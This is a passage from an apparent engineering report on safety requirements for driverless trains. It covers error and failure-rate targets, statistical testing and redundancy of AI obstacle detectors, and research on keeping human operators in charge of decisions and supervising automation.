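For a driver who meets a clearly recognisable obstacle, the project assumed skill-based performance, good conditions and too much stress, which gives an HEP of 0.001. With RARA, it treated the obstacle as a warning that calls for a simple reaction. It then adjusted for shortage of time, lack of supervision and shift work, assuming that between a quarter and half of each condition's maximum effect applied, and obtained an HEP between 0.00294 and 0.00864. A nominal HEP of 0.0004 and maximum effects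 of 11, 3 and 2.6 reproduce both ends of this range. If all three conditions had their full effect, these values would give an HEP of 0.034.

The estimates differ much more when the driver cannot immediately tell whether an object is an obstacle. RARA then gives HEPs of up to 1, and Hinzen's estimates differ from RARA's by up to a factor of 100. Braband and colleagues suspect that this is because Hinzen's method leaves out perception errors, and they consider RARA more realistic here.

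The 1% target is therefore slightly more lenient than the highest estimate for a clear obstacle and ten times more lenient than the lowest. For an unclear obstacle, it may be far stricter than the driver's performance. It is a reasonable round number, but the same estimates could also support 0.1%. There is no measured miss rate to help choose between the two, because the German simulator data that Tagiew and Balaji published contain reaction times and distances.

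### Failure rates and credit for barriers

Europe's Rail based its failure-rate limits on the severity of the accident. It used the EU limits of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for catastrophic outcomes and 10⁻⁷ for critical ones, and added limits of 10⁻⁶ for accidents that could only injure people and 10⁻⁵ for those that could cause only minor injuries.

It then relaxed these limits where something outside the automated system could prevent the accident. Such a barrier may be technical, like a train protection system that brakes a speeding train. It may be human, like an attendant who checks that nobody is left on board. It may also be physical, since a train whose brakes are released will roll away only if the track slopes. In simplified form, the calculation is

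final limit = starting limit / probability that the barriers fail

If a barrier fails once in 100 times, a starting limit of 10⁻⁹ becomes 10⁻⁷.

The credit for a technical barrier depends on its failure rate and on how often someone inspects it. With a fault rate of *λ* per hour and an inspection every *T* hours, the barrier is out of order about *λT*/2 of the time. For a fault rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, that is 0.0012% of the time with daily inspections and 0.036% with monthly ones. The credit for a human barrier depends on the task, the working conditions and the stress, which are close to Hinzen's categories. Human error probabilities therefore affect the result even though the calculation does not start from a driver.

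The function "Regulate traction and braking effort" shows how this works. It belongs to the module that drives the train, and it controls the motors and brakes. The next table lists its main hazards and the barriers outside the module.

| Hazard | Barriers |
|---|---|
| The train goes too fast | The train protection system applies the emergency brake |
| The train moves while passengers are boarding | An interlock blocks traction until all doors are closed and locked, and other systems hold the train at a standstill |
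| The motors apply too much force | Only proposals so far |

Too much force can pull a train apart, and curves and points are especially sensitive to it. The safety analysts proposed that the train's control system should monitor the force. The designers replied that the train protection system could cut the traction and that the driving module could use information about the freight. The analysts objected that something would first have to detect the excessive force, and that better information for the driving module doesn't protect the train when that module fails.

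The final limit for the function is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which falls in the band for safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2). This could be a catastrophic limit relaxed a hundredfold or an unrelaxed critical limit. Europe's Rail explains its calculation method in a separate document.

### Why the driving module missed the lowest class

The designers had assumed that the driving module would need only "Basic Integrity", the class below SIL 1, which applies when the limit is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour or higher. This would keep development cheap and let GoA2 trains, which have a driver, use the same module. Europe's Rail could not confirm the assumption, because seven of the module's 14 functions had stricter limits.

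| Function of the driving module | Final limit per hour | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Start opening the doors | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Determine the module's own state | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Check the conditions for departure | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Compute speed and acceleration | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Keep to the timetable and save energy | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

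The door function has the strictest limit. Existing equipment prevents the doors from opening while the train is moving, but an independent check that a stopped train is aligned with the platform is only a proposal.

The module might still qualify after a redesign. Europe's Rail suggests documenting existing barriers that the analysis may have overlooked, adding new ones, or having another module supervise dangerous commands. Part of the requirement would then fall on those barriers or on the supervising module. If a supervisor caught 99% of wrong traction commands, the limit for the traction function could rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, but someone would have to prove that the supervisor missed no more than 1%.

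### Comparing 1% with one in a billion hours

Europe's Rail left obstacle detection to another team, so it never required a detector to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹. Applying the limit to safe.trAIn's detector nevertheless shows how different the two approaches are. Suppose that a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives

0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour

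This rate is 10,000 times the catastrophic limit and 100 times the critical one. To meet the catastrophic limit, the detector could miss only one obstacle in a million. A driver with an HEP of 0.00864 would miss 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ obstacles per hour and would exceed both limits by almost as much as the detector does.

The EU limits apply to failures of technical systems, such as a broken circuit that keeps a door from locking. The 1% is the miss rate of a fault-free detector in an open environment, so even electronics a thousand times more reliable would barely lower the total miss rate. If a fault that disables the detector occurs once in a million hours and a daily test finds it, the detector is out of order 0.0012% of the time. This raises the total miss rate from 1% to about 1.001%.

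There is a reason to apply the strict limit to both kinds of failure, because the cause makes no difference to a person on the track, but this would hold the machine to a standard that the railway's drivers have never met. It would also count every miss as a catastrophe, although some obstacles are branches or small animals, and drivers often cannot stop in time even for obstacles they see. If one miss in 100 led to a death that detection would have prevented, the rate of such deaths would be 10⁻⁷ per hour.

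Railways also accept failure rates above 10⁻⁹ for some kinds of obstacle detection. The driverless metro in Nuremberg, which opened in 2008, follows a German specification for protecting people on the track at stations. The specification uses a ball 30 cm across as its test object, and the hazards it covers lead to a SIL 1 requirement. Braband and colleagues consider it suitable for main-line trains entering a station, but not for trains passing through at speed.

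ATO-RISK derived an hourly limit for collisions with obstacles on the open line using a German standard that scores an accident's severity and the barriers against it. The project compared this limit with hourly rates based on RARA, Hinzen's method and a general criterion for acceptable risk of death. The chart of these four results starts at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. Braband and colleagues report that the results agreed in order of magnitude, the only agreement the project required. This supports the general range, but a tenfold difference can still change the integrity level by one.

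The hourly result also depends on who counts as an obstacle. ATO-RISK derived no detection requirement for trespassers or people attempting suicide, because German law already forbids them to be on the track. It called only for the best possible detection of these groups. It analysed the risk for children, people with disabilities and people who slip down a bank onto the line. Zeller, by contrast, includes trespassers among the people safe.trAIn's detector must protect.

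A camera cannot distinguish someone who climbed over a fence from someone who slipped down a bank, so the difference hardly affects how the detector works. But it can change the calculated risk. If nine out of ten obstacles in the example were trespassers, excluding them would reduce the calculated rate of dangerous misses from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per hour without any improvement in the detector.

### How much testing each figure needs

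To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1% of obstacles, testers need 299 independent encounters without a miss. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass this test with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. By the same reasoning, showing a failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need about 600 years to accumulate those hours.

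Engineers therefore support claims of very low failure rates with strict development rules and calculations based on component data. This works less well for a detector that has learned from examples. DLR's *ATO application scenarios* explains that engineers can no longer prove such systems safe by fully analysing how they work. Carmakers faced the same problem and turned to testing with a defined set of scenarios.

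A test of 299 encounters that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A detector that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the rate the target allows, has only a 22% chance of passing. A test of 773 encounters that allows up to three misses provides the same confidence, and the same detector would have a 46% chance of passing it.

The encounters must be independent, and successive images of one obstacle are not. Statisticians can estimate how many independent observations a set of images is worth:

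effective number = number of images / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of images per encounter and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. Suppose testers have 15 images from each of 20 encounters, or 300 in total, and the correlation is 0.9. The 300 images are then equivalent to about 22 independent ones. Even if the detector made no errors on these images, its true miss rate could be as high as 13%.

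Separate encounters can be correlated too. If the same actor in the same jacket crosses the track 299 times, the test provides little evidence about other people. The same applies to simulated scenes that reuse a few digital figures, and Zeller and Schnitzer could not show that the differences between artificial and real images were harmless. Testers must also keep images of the same encounter from appearing in both the training and test data, or the detector may simply recognise a scene it has already learned.

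Trains in service provide more varied encounters. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme, is having a Bosch obstacle detector tested on a train in the Stuttgart suburban network. The detector runs in "shadow mode", so it does not affect how the train drives. At one obstacle per 1,000 hours, a train running 5,000 hours a year would need about 60 years to encounter 299 obstacles, while 60 trains could do it in one year.

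Shadow mode also lets engineers compare the driver and the detector on the same obstacles, which is the most direct test of "as good as driver". But it would not reveal an obstacle that both miss, unless the train hits it.

### Recall and human error probability

Even when measured over enough independent encounters, a detector's recall is not quite equivalent to a driver's HEP, because recall covers only detection, whereas ATO-RISK treated the driver's action as a whole, from noticing the obstacle to braking. Suppose that a detector misses 1% of obstacles, that the software then assigns 0.5% of the detected ones to the wrong track, and that the train fails to brake for 0.5% of the rest. The train then fails to respond to about 2% of obstacles, about twice the benchmark rate, even though the detector meets its target.

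Recall also depends on the mix of scenes in the test data. Suppose a detector misses 0.2% of obstacles by day and 5% at night. If 90% of the test scenes are in daylight, the overall miss rate is 0.68% and the detector passes. But if half the obstacles in service appear at night, it will miss 2.6% of all obstacles. Braband and colleagues therefore call for a representative database of test cases that covers all relevant conditions. Separate limits for day and night would make the result less dependent on the mix.

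The HEPs closest to 1% apply only to obstacles that a driver can clearly recognise. If the test data also contain half-hidden or ambiguous objects, the machine's task is harder than the one the benchmark is based on. Leaving those objects out would make the comparison fairer, but the test would then omit the cases where an unrecognised danger is most likely to kill someone.

Engineers can reduce some of these differences. Zeller counts hits and misses according to the definition of the safety function, so engineers can count a detection too late for braking as a miss. They can also measure the response of the whole train instead of the detector alone. The kind of evidence would still differ, because recall comes from a test, while ATO-RISK's HEPs come from tables and expert judgement.

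Zeller also questions whether such measurements are evidence that a detector meets a safety requirement. In safe.trAIn, the argument combined recall with a controlled development process, redundant detectors, monitoring in service, and checks on whether the software reached the right result for the right reason. One check measures how much of a network's "attention" falls on the track when its task is to find the track. These checks may reveal that a detector has learned to rely on the background, but they do not provide a miss rate.

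### Redundant detectors on a freight train

Combining several detectors could close the gap between 1% and one in a million. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) calculates the risk for slow freight trains with no staff on board. The design has three independent two-channel modules and a voter that combines their results. The calculation includes a statistical estimate of how often neural networks misclassify their inputs. The resulting hazard rate is acceptable for certain applications "under certain not unreasonable assumptions".

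A simpler calculation shows how much the result depends on independence. Suppose that each module misses 1% of obstacles and that the train continues only if all three report a clear track. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same obstacle is 0.01³, or one in a million. With an obstacle every 1,000 hours, this gives 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per hour.

Now suppose that some of the misses have a cause that affects all three modules at once, such as fog. If *p* is the miss rate of one module and *β* is the share of its misses with a common cause, the probability that all three miss the obstacle is approximately

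*βp* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)³

The table gives the results for a miss rate of 1% per module.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Obstacles missed by all three | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| All | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ |

If only one miss in 100 has a common cause, the system misses about 100 times as many obstacles as it would if all misses were independent. Adding a fourth module would barely help, because the common cause would affect it too.

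Designers can reduce common causes of failure by making the modules different. The safe.trAIn design combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and uses detectors with and without AI. Darkness impairs a camera much more than lidar, so the two should rarely miss the same person at night. But heavy fog can impair both, and detectors trained on the same recordings may miss the same obstacles. A separate component finds the track, and if it chooses the wrong one, the train may ignore an obstacle that every detector has found.

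Showing directly that two redundant modules together miss no more than one obstacle in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 independent encounters, and showing a rate of one in a million takes about three million. Multiplying the modules' individual miss rates avoids this testing only if their misses are independent.

A smaller test can at least reveal strong dependence. Suppose two modules each miss 30 of 3,000 obstacles. If they were independent, they would share 0.3 misses on average. If they shared five, the engineers would have to abandon the assumption of independence. If they shared none, that would be encouraging, but up to about 10% of one module's misses could still coincide with the other's in the long run.

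More modules can also cause more false alarms. If each of three modules stops the train unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours and any module can stop it alone, the train will make a false stop about once in 333 hours. Requiring two modules to agree would reduce the false stops, but the train would then not stop for an obstacle that only one module detected.

### Barriers that depended on the driver

Independence matters just as much for the barriers that Europe's Rail uses to relax its limits. It assumes these barriers are fully independent of the three modules it analysed. On a conventional train, however, several safeguards depend on the driver to watch the track, sound the horn, apply the brake and respond to alarms, so removing the driver affects all of them.

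Europe's Rail notes, for the function that controls the horn, that prompt braking can avoid a collision when the perception system detects an obstacle. Braking helps if the horn is broken, but if the perception system misses a person, the train will neither sound the horn nor brake. An analyst who credited the horn and the brake each with a hundredfold reduction would relax the limit by a factor of 10,000, even though both depend on the same detection.

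The passenger alarm has a similar problem. On current trains, the alarm sounds in the cab, and the train brakes automatically if the driver does not acknowledge it within ten seconds. The driver can override the braking if the train is in a tunnel or on fire. Without a driver, the alarm could go to a control centre, but the train may not always have a connection. Europe's Rail warns that braking automatically when no reply arrives could then be dangerous, and asks whether the EU requirements need to change.

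Barriers can depend on the system they are meant to protect against, as in the case of fire. The function that monitors the fire alarm has a final limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which requires only Basic Integrity. One of its listed barriers is the train's ability to keep running until it reaches a safe place, but this works only if the driving module still controls traction correctly. Europe's Rail raises this problem and leaves open whether the driving module should meet a stricter requirement. Some other barriers, such as coordinating an evacuation without staff, are still proposals.

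Some existing risk analyses for other railway equipment also count on staff to reduce the risk. Those analyses may no longer be valid on a driverless train, even if nobody changes the equipment. A railway would have to find each such assumption and assign the staff's task to a machine, a remote operator or someone else.

A driver who falls ill stops watching, braking and answering alarms at the same time, so the driver is also a common cause of failure for all three tasks. Trains therefore have a vigilance device that checks whether the driver is still responding. An automated train could be safer in this respect if separate modules did these tasks and one could stop the train when another failed. But a train that sometimes runs with a driver also needs a new function that switches the vigilance device off for driverless running. If the device stayed off when a driver took over, nothing would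 detect that the driver had collapsed. Europe's Rail limits such failures to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

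## Why operators are kept at the decision level

Even if a machine watches the track better than the driver does, the driver can still decide what the train should do. The machine could mark a person on a screen in the cab and leave the driver to choose between the horn and the brake. In many designs, a machine similarly gathers and interprets information and an operator decides.

### Four stages of a task

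Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages that engineers can automate separately. The table applies these stages to a train.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Cameras and lidar record the line ahead |
| Analysing information | Software finds a person beside the track and predicts that they will step onto it |
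| Choosing an action | The driver or the software decides to sound the horn now and to brake if the person doesn't move |
| Carrying out the action | The horn sounds and the brakes apply |

The decision level is the stage at which a person or machine chooses the action. A machine can take over this stage by degrees. It may list the options, recommend one, act unless the operator objects in time, or act alone. An operator with ten seconds to object has some control, but much less than one who picks from a list. On the 737 MAX, MCAS performed all four stages itself, and the pilots could only counteract what it had done.

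In a worked example about air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues advise automating the acquisition and analysis of information to a high level if the automation is reliable. Where a wrong decision could have serious consequences, they would let the machine do no more than recommend an action. If a machine does choose in a risky situation, they want a person to take some part in carrying out the choice, so that there is a last chance to notice an error. They reason that operators who no longer choose actions may lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much and get out of practice, which matters if they have to take over when it fails.

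### Performance when the automation fails

The lumberjack effect predicts that the more a machine does, the better the results should be while it works and the worse they should be when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of these researchers published in 2014 to test this prediction.

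Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions twice, by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of +1 means performance improved with each increase in automation, and −1 means it worsened with each increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
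|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. This result is the main experimental support for keeping operators involved in decisions.

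The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a failure. Both of those, including *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came from researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The rankings also ignore effect size, so a statistically significant drop of 2% counts as much as one of 50%. An engineer cannot use these correlations to work out how often an operator will fail to take over.

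Other experiments support parts of the pattern. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots did other tasks. Pilots who kept the final decision to release the weapon responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots whose computer also released it.

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) found a more mixed result in a simulated submarine. Participants classified nearby vessels unaided, classified them with automated recommendations, or had automation classify them. When the automation began to make errors late in the task, participants who received recommendations were more likely to notice than those whose automation acted alone. However, those with recommendations performed their other tasks worse than people without automation. Participants whose automation acted alone performed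 those tasks as well as people without automation, were just as aware of the situation, and did no worse when they went back to working manually.

### Do the results apply to professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students. In one of these, military personnel working outside their own field performed worse with more automation, even while it was working. In another, airline pilots performed better with more automation, as expected. The other two experiments found no effect. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and the degree of automation made no difference. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about how professionals cope when highly automated equipment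 fails.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed an experiment with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. The crews used a computerised system that helped them follow procedures and could do more or less of the work itself. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation improved.

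Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect, because the procedure system never failed. The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close. Crews may well handle plant faults better when the system does more, but this is little evidence of how they perform when the system itself gives wrong advice. Similarly, on a train, a detector that works normally may free the driver to deal with a brake fault, but the driver may still fail to notice when the detector misses a person.

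The reply also questioned the measurements. In the awareness test, crews judged which readings were important, so they could do well without knowing whether a valve was open or closed. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues concede, however, that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to complex work.

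In most of these experiments, the automation also failed without a pattern participants could learn. A driver who has used a camera for months may know it performs badly in fog and watch more carefully then. Professionals could therefore be better than the students at catching errors, but only for failures they have learned to expect.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation are useful to designers. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels and later dropped them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in ways that do not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody in the audience reported finding the levels useful. The boundary between analysis and decision can also be unclear. A screen that shows one obstacle in flashing red only displays information, but most drivers would take it as advice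 to brake.

Generative AI reopens the question because it can perform all four stages for people with no training. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) leaves open whether the effect will be weaker, stronger or different in kind in that case.

### Cases that no requirement foresaw

Another reason to keep operators making decisions, besides these experiments, is that engineers cannot write a requirement for every unfamiliar situation. Taylor and MacLeod see the human role in advanced systems as increasingly one of dealing with uncertainty that no machine can handle automatically. On a railway, such uncertainty can come from a fault that is hard to diagnose or from sports fans forcing the doors open, both examples from the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*, written by Niels Brandenburger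 of DLR.

Brandenburger adds an economic reason. Engineers can automate routine driving fairly easily, but each remaining situation takes more effort to automate and occurs less often. Beyond some point, employing people to handle the rest is cheaper than automating it. Brandenburger proposes a train that drives itself, detects when a situation exceeds its abilities and calls an operator in a control centre.

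But an operator who is available to decide may still decide badly. In the Norwegian simulator study, some trained crews kept following a procedure when they needed to reason, and ATO-RISK's error probabilities for knowledge-based tasks ranged from 5% to 50%. A machine could match that performance without being good at unfamiliar situations, but nobody has measured either well enough to say which is better.

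The operator can also help only if the machine calls. Suppose that a train's software handles 60% of unfamiliar situations safely and a remote operator would handle 80%. If the software recognises only half of these situations as unfamiliar, and they are no easier or harder than the others, the two together will handle

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

so half of the operator's advantage is lost. Even a call for help may not be enough. In Austin, a Waymo car did ask a remote assistant about a school bus and received the wrong answer.

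### Operators as a check on the machine

People and machines tend to make different errors, so an operator who makes the decisions might catch the machine's errors while the machine makes up for lapses in the operator's attention. This argument applies even in familiar situations, but the operator can also reject the machine's advice when it is correct.

Suppose that a machine recommends the wrong action in 1% of cases and that the operator catches 90% of these errors. That leaves 0.1% of cases with an uncorrected error. If the operator also wrongly rejects 1% of the correct recommendations, this adds 0.99%:

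0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0109

The operator and machine together are now wrong in 1.09% of cases, slightly more often than the machine alone. With these figures, the operator improves the result only if they wrongly reject fewer than about one in 110 correct recommendations. This limit becomes stricter as the machine improves, falling to about one in 1,100 if the machine is wrong in only 0.1% of cases.

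Operators may also catch far fewer than 90% of errors. In a flight simulator experiment reported by Mosier and colleagues in 1992, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. The cockpit instruments showed which engine was burning, but 75% of the pilots followed the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. The pilots using the automated checklist had the information they needed and made the final decision, but that authority did not by itself make them an independent check.

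An operator's display can make the check better or worse. In an air traffic control simulation with 192 participants, one tool highlighted aircraft that were too close to each other and another resolved the conflicts automatically. When the resolving tool failed but the highlighting still worked, participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had no highlighting. When both tools failed, participants missed the failure more often than those who had never had highlighting, apparently because they relied on it to know where to look.

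On a train, a screen marking obstacles will help the driver check an automatic brake only if the screen and the brake use different detectors. If the same software controls both, the driver may look less carefully in the cases where the brake needs a backup.

### Who answers for the decision

Some decisions require choosing between harms. Emergency braking may save someone on the track but throw standing passengers to the floor. Many people want a human to make such choices and answer for them afterwards, and a machine cannot be questioned at an inquiry or lose its licence.

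However, a driver with two seconds to act does not weigh harms carefully. A regulator or legislature could decide the priorities in advance, after a public debate, and engineers could then program them. People would still make the decision, but with more time to think. Waymo did something similar when it ranked stopping for a school bus above keeping out of its way, although the company made that choice itself. This approach works only for conflicts that somebody anticipated, so an accountable operator is needed most when a situation is unfamiliar and slow enough for a person to consider it.

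Accountability can also become a pretence. If one person supervises 20 driverless trains and has five seconds to object to each decision, the law may hold them responsible for a decision they had no real chance to examine. Brandenburger warns against this mismatch and recommends assigning responsibility for an action, wherever possible, to whoever performs it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows this principle for cars. While an authorised car drives itself, the company behind it is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences.

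Brandenburger also notes that current railway law calls for human supervision and that the public expects high safety standards. A railway needs approval and passengers, so these are good reasons to keep operators now. They are weaker as arguments about safety, because laws can change as evidence accumulates and passengers have accepted driverless metros for decades.

### Functions that cannot wait for a person

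Some decisions leave no time for a person. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 20 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. An automatic emergency brake that reacts in 0.3 seconds and slows the car at 8 m/s² needs

13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 16.2 m

and stops almost 4 m short of the pedestrian. If the system first asked the driver to confirm, and this took 1.5 seconds, the car would travel 21 m and hit the pedestrian before it began to brake.

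Parasuraman and colleagues accept this exception. They give the example of a nuclear reactor that shuts itself down when it detects certain serious problems, because operators could not reliably respond in time.

The limit can be longer than a few seconds. The HCR/ORE model of response times can show when waiting for a person does more harm than good. If crews take a median of 60 seconds to respond to an alarm and only 30 seconds are available, the model's average value for such cues predicts that about 89% of crews will respond too late. A machine that chose the wrong action one time in ten would do far better. With 240 seconds available, fewer than 1% of crews would be too late, and waiting for their judgement could be worthwhile.

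Automation suits these functions for reasons besides speed. Train protection compares the train's speed with the distance to the point where it must stop, so the condition for braking is a calculation that engineers can test. Braking is also usually the safe choice. The system normally leaves the driver in control until the driver fails to slow down in time, so it does not replace the driver's judgement about anything else. An evacuation has none of these features. The conditions that make one necessary are hard to define, and people can die whether they leave the train or stay on it.

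Driverless metros are a stronger counterexample because they run all day without a driver's decisions. But the human decisions have mostly moved to the design office and the control centre, where people usually have more time to make them.

### What regulators require

In aviation, a regulator can keep operators in their roles without proving that automation would be dangerous. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly during cruise while the other rests, with more cockpit automation to support the pilot on duty. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea and published the conclusions in 2025. The study could not sufficiently demonstrate that such flights, with current cockpits, would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty.

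The concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the time a resting pilot needs to become fully alert, and the loss of cross-checks between pilots. In effect, EASA treated the two-pilot cockpit as a reference system and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to change it. The study did not show that one pilot would be less safe, and a future cockpit might meet the standard. Because a human pilot would have remained in charge under either arrangement, the study concerned how many people are needed to make decisions reliably.

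Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a more general requirement that providers design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

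Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. An automatic brake could comply without anyone confirming each use, if people can monitor it and intervene when appropriate. A stricter rule applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people normally have to verify a match from these systems before anyone acts on it.

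The article covers AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying gas, water or electricity, so it matters for control rooms. It does not apply directly to trains, cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for control rooms of this kind and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

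Article 14 specifies what an overseer must be able to do, but not how often they must succeed. Even with clear displays, a warning about relying too much on the machine and a stop button, an operator might follow wrong advice as often as the pilots with the automated checklist did. To test whether oversight is effective, an engineer would need limits on the share of wrong outputs the operator may miss and on how long the operator may take to intervene.

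## What can be required of an operator who supervises

When a railway relies on an operator to catch a machine's errors, the operator is part of the safety function, so the operator's performance needs a requirement and a test, just as the machine's does.

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why operators struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it doesn't. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they no longer use. By the time they take over, something has already gone wrong, and handling it may require more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators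 get the least practice. An alarm can spare the operator from constant watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails.

### Watching and taking over

Norman Mackworth measured how attention declines during monitoring in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force found that radar operators were missing submarines. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key when it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26–28% in each of the next three. These percentages don't apply directly to train supervisors, who may wait months for a real fault, but they show that attention can drop within one short shift.

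An operator also needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when nothing dangerous was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest in both conditions took more than 20 seconds, long enough to travel over 600 m. People react faster in an emergency, but a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may not yet understand the traffic.

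UN Regulation No. 157 allows for such delays. An automated car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Most of the drivers in the simulator would have responded by then, and the car would have begun to stop for the rest.

At GoA2, train drivers have a similar supervising role. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) expect these drivers to get bored and tired and to react more slowly, based on earlier research and an analysis of drivers' tasks on a Swedish line. They also ran a simulation in the Netherlands with seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes) and six network controllers (who reschedule trains). The operators worked through the same delay and disruption scenarios, first without automatic train operation (ATO) and then with it, and rated their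 workload from 1 to 7.

| Average workload | Delay, without ATO | Delay, with ATO | Disruption, without ATO | Disruption, with ATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The drivers' workload barely changed, so the simulation does not confirm that they will have too little to do. The controllers' workload rose, but the increase was statistically significant only in the delay scenario. Automatic trains follow the planned times closely, so network controllers had to change the plan after delays that traffic controllers would previously have handled locally. The software did not help the network controllers find or resolve conflicts.

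The controllers found the scenarios easier the second time, which should have lowered their workload, but software faults and an unfamiliar area may have raised it. Technical problems also prevented the researchers from analysing performance, so they know that controllers felt busier but not whether they made more errors. Whether controllers make more errors matters for a train's safety if its driver, or the train itself, has to call one for help.

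The drivers also wanted their display to show when the automation was due to brake, since they could be blamed for its errors. Without this information, a driver approaching a red signal cannot tell whether the automation will brake late or has failed, and waiting to find out uses up braking distance.

### Remote drivers in the Dutch trials

Moving the supervisor to a control centre makes the job harder. Naumann, Petersen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Neue Arbeitsplätze im automatisierten Bahnverkehr* German tests of a tablet for driving trains remotely. Operators had the highest workload and the lowest situation awareness when they were away from the cab and relied only on video. Driving from a control centre was the hardest condition because it was furthest from the train and had the longest delays.

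The Dutch railway operator NS and the manufacturer CAF tested remote driving, remote supervision and fully automatic running between Hengelo and Enschede, with a control centre about 120 km away in Utrecht. A safety driver was on board in all three trials. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes 92 runs in which train drivers controlled the train remotely. The drivers quickly learned to accelerate and brake, but had trouble judging speed and distance. Several reached 132 km/h on a 125 km/h line because they could not feel the train's movement.

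At the station where the researchers measured stopping accuracy, the average error was 0.3 m, but some drivers missed the mark by more than 20 m. Stops beyond the mark appear to have cancelled out stops short of it in the average. A requirement for stopping accuracy should therefore limit individual errors as well as the average.

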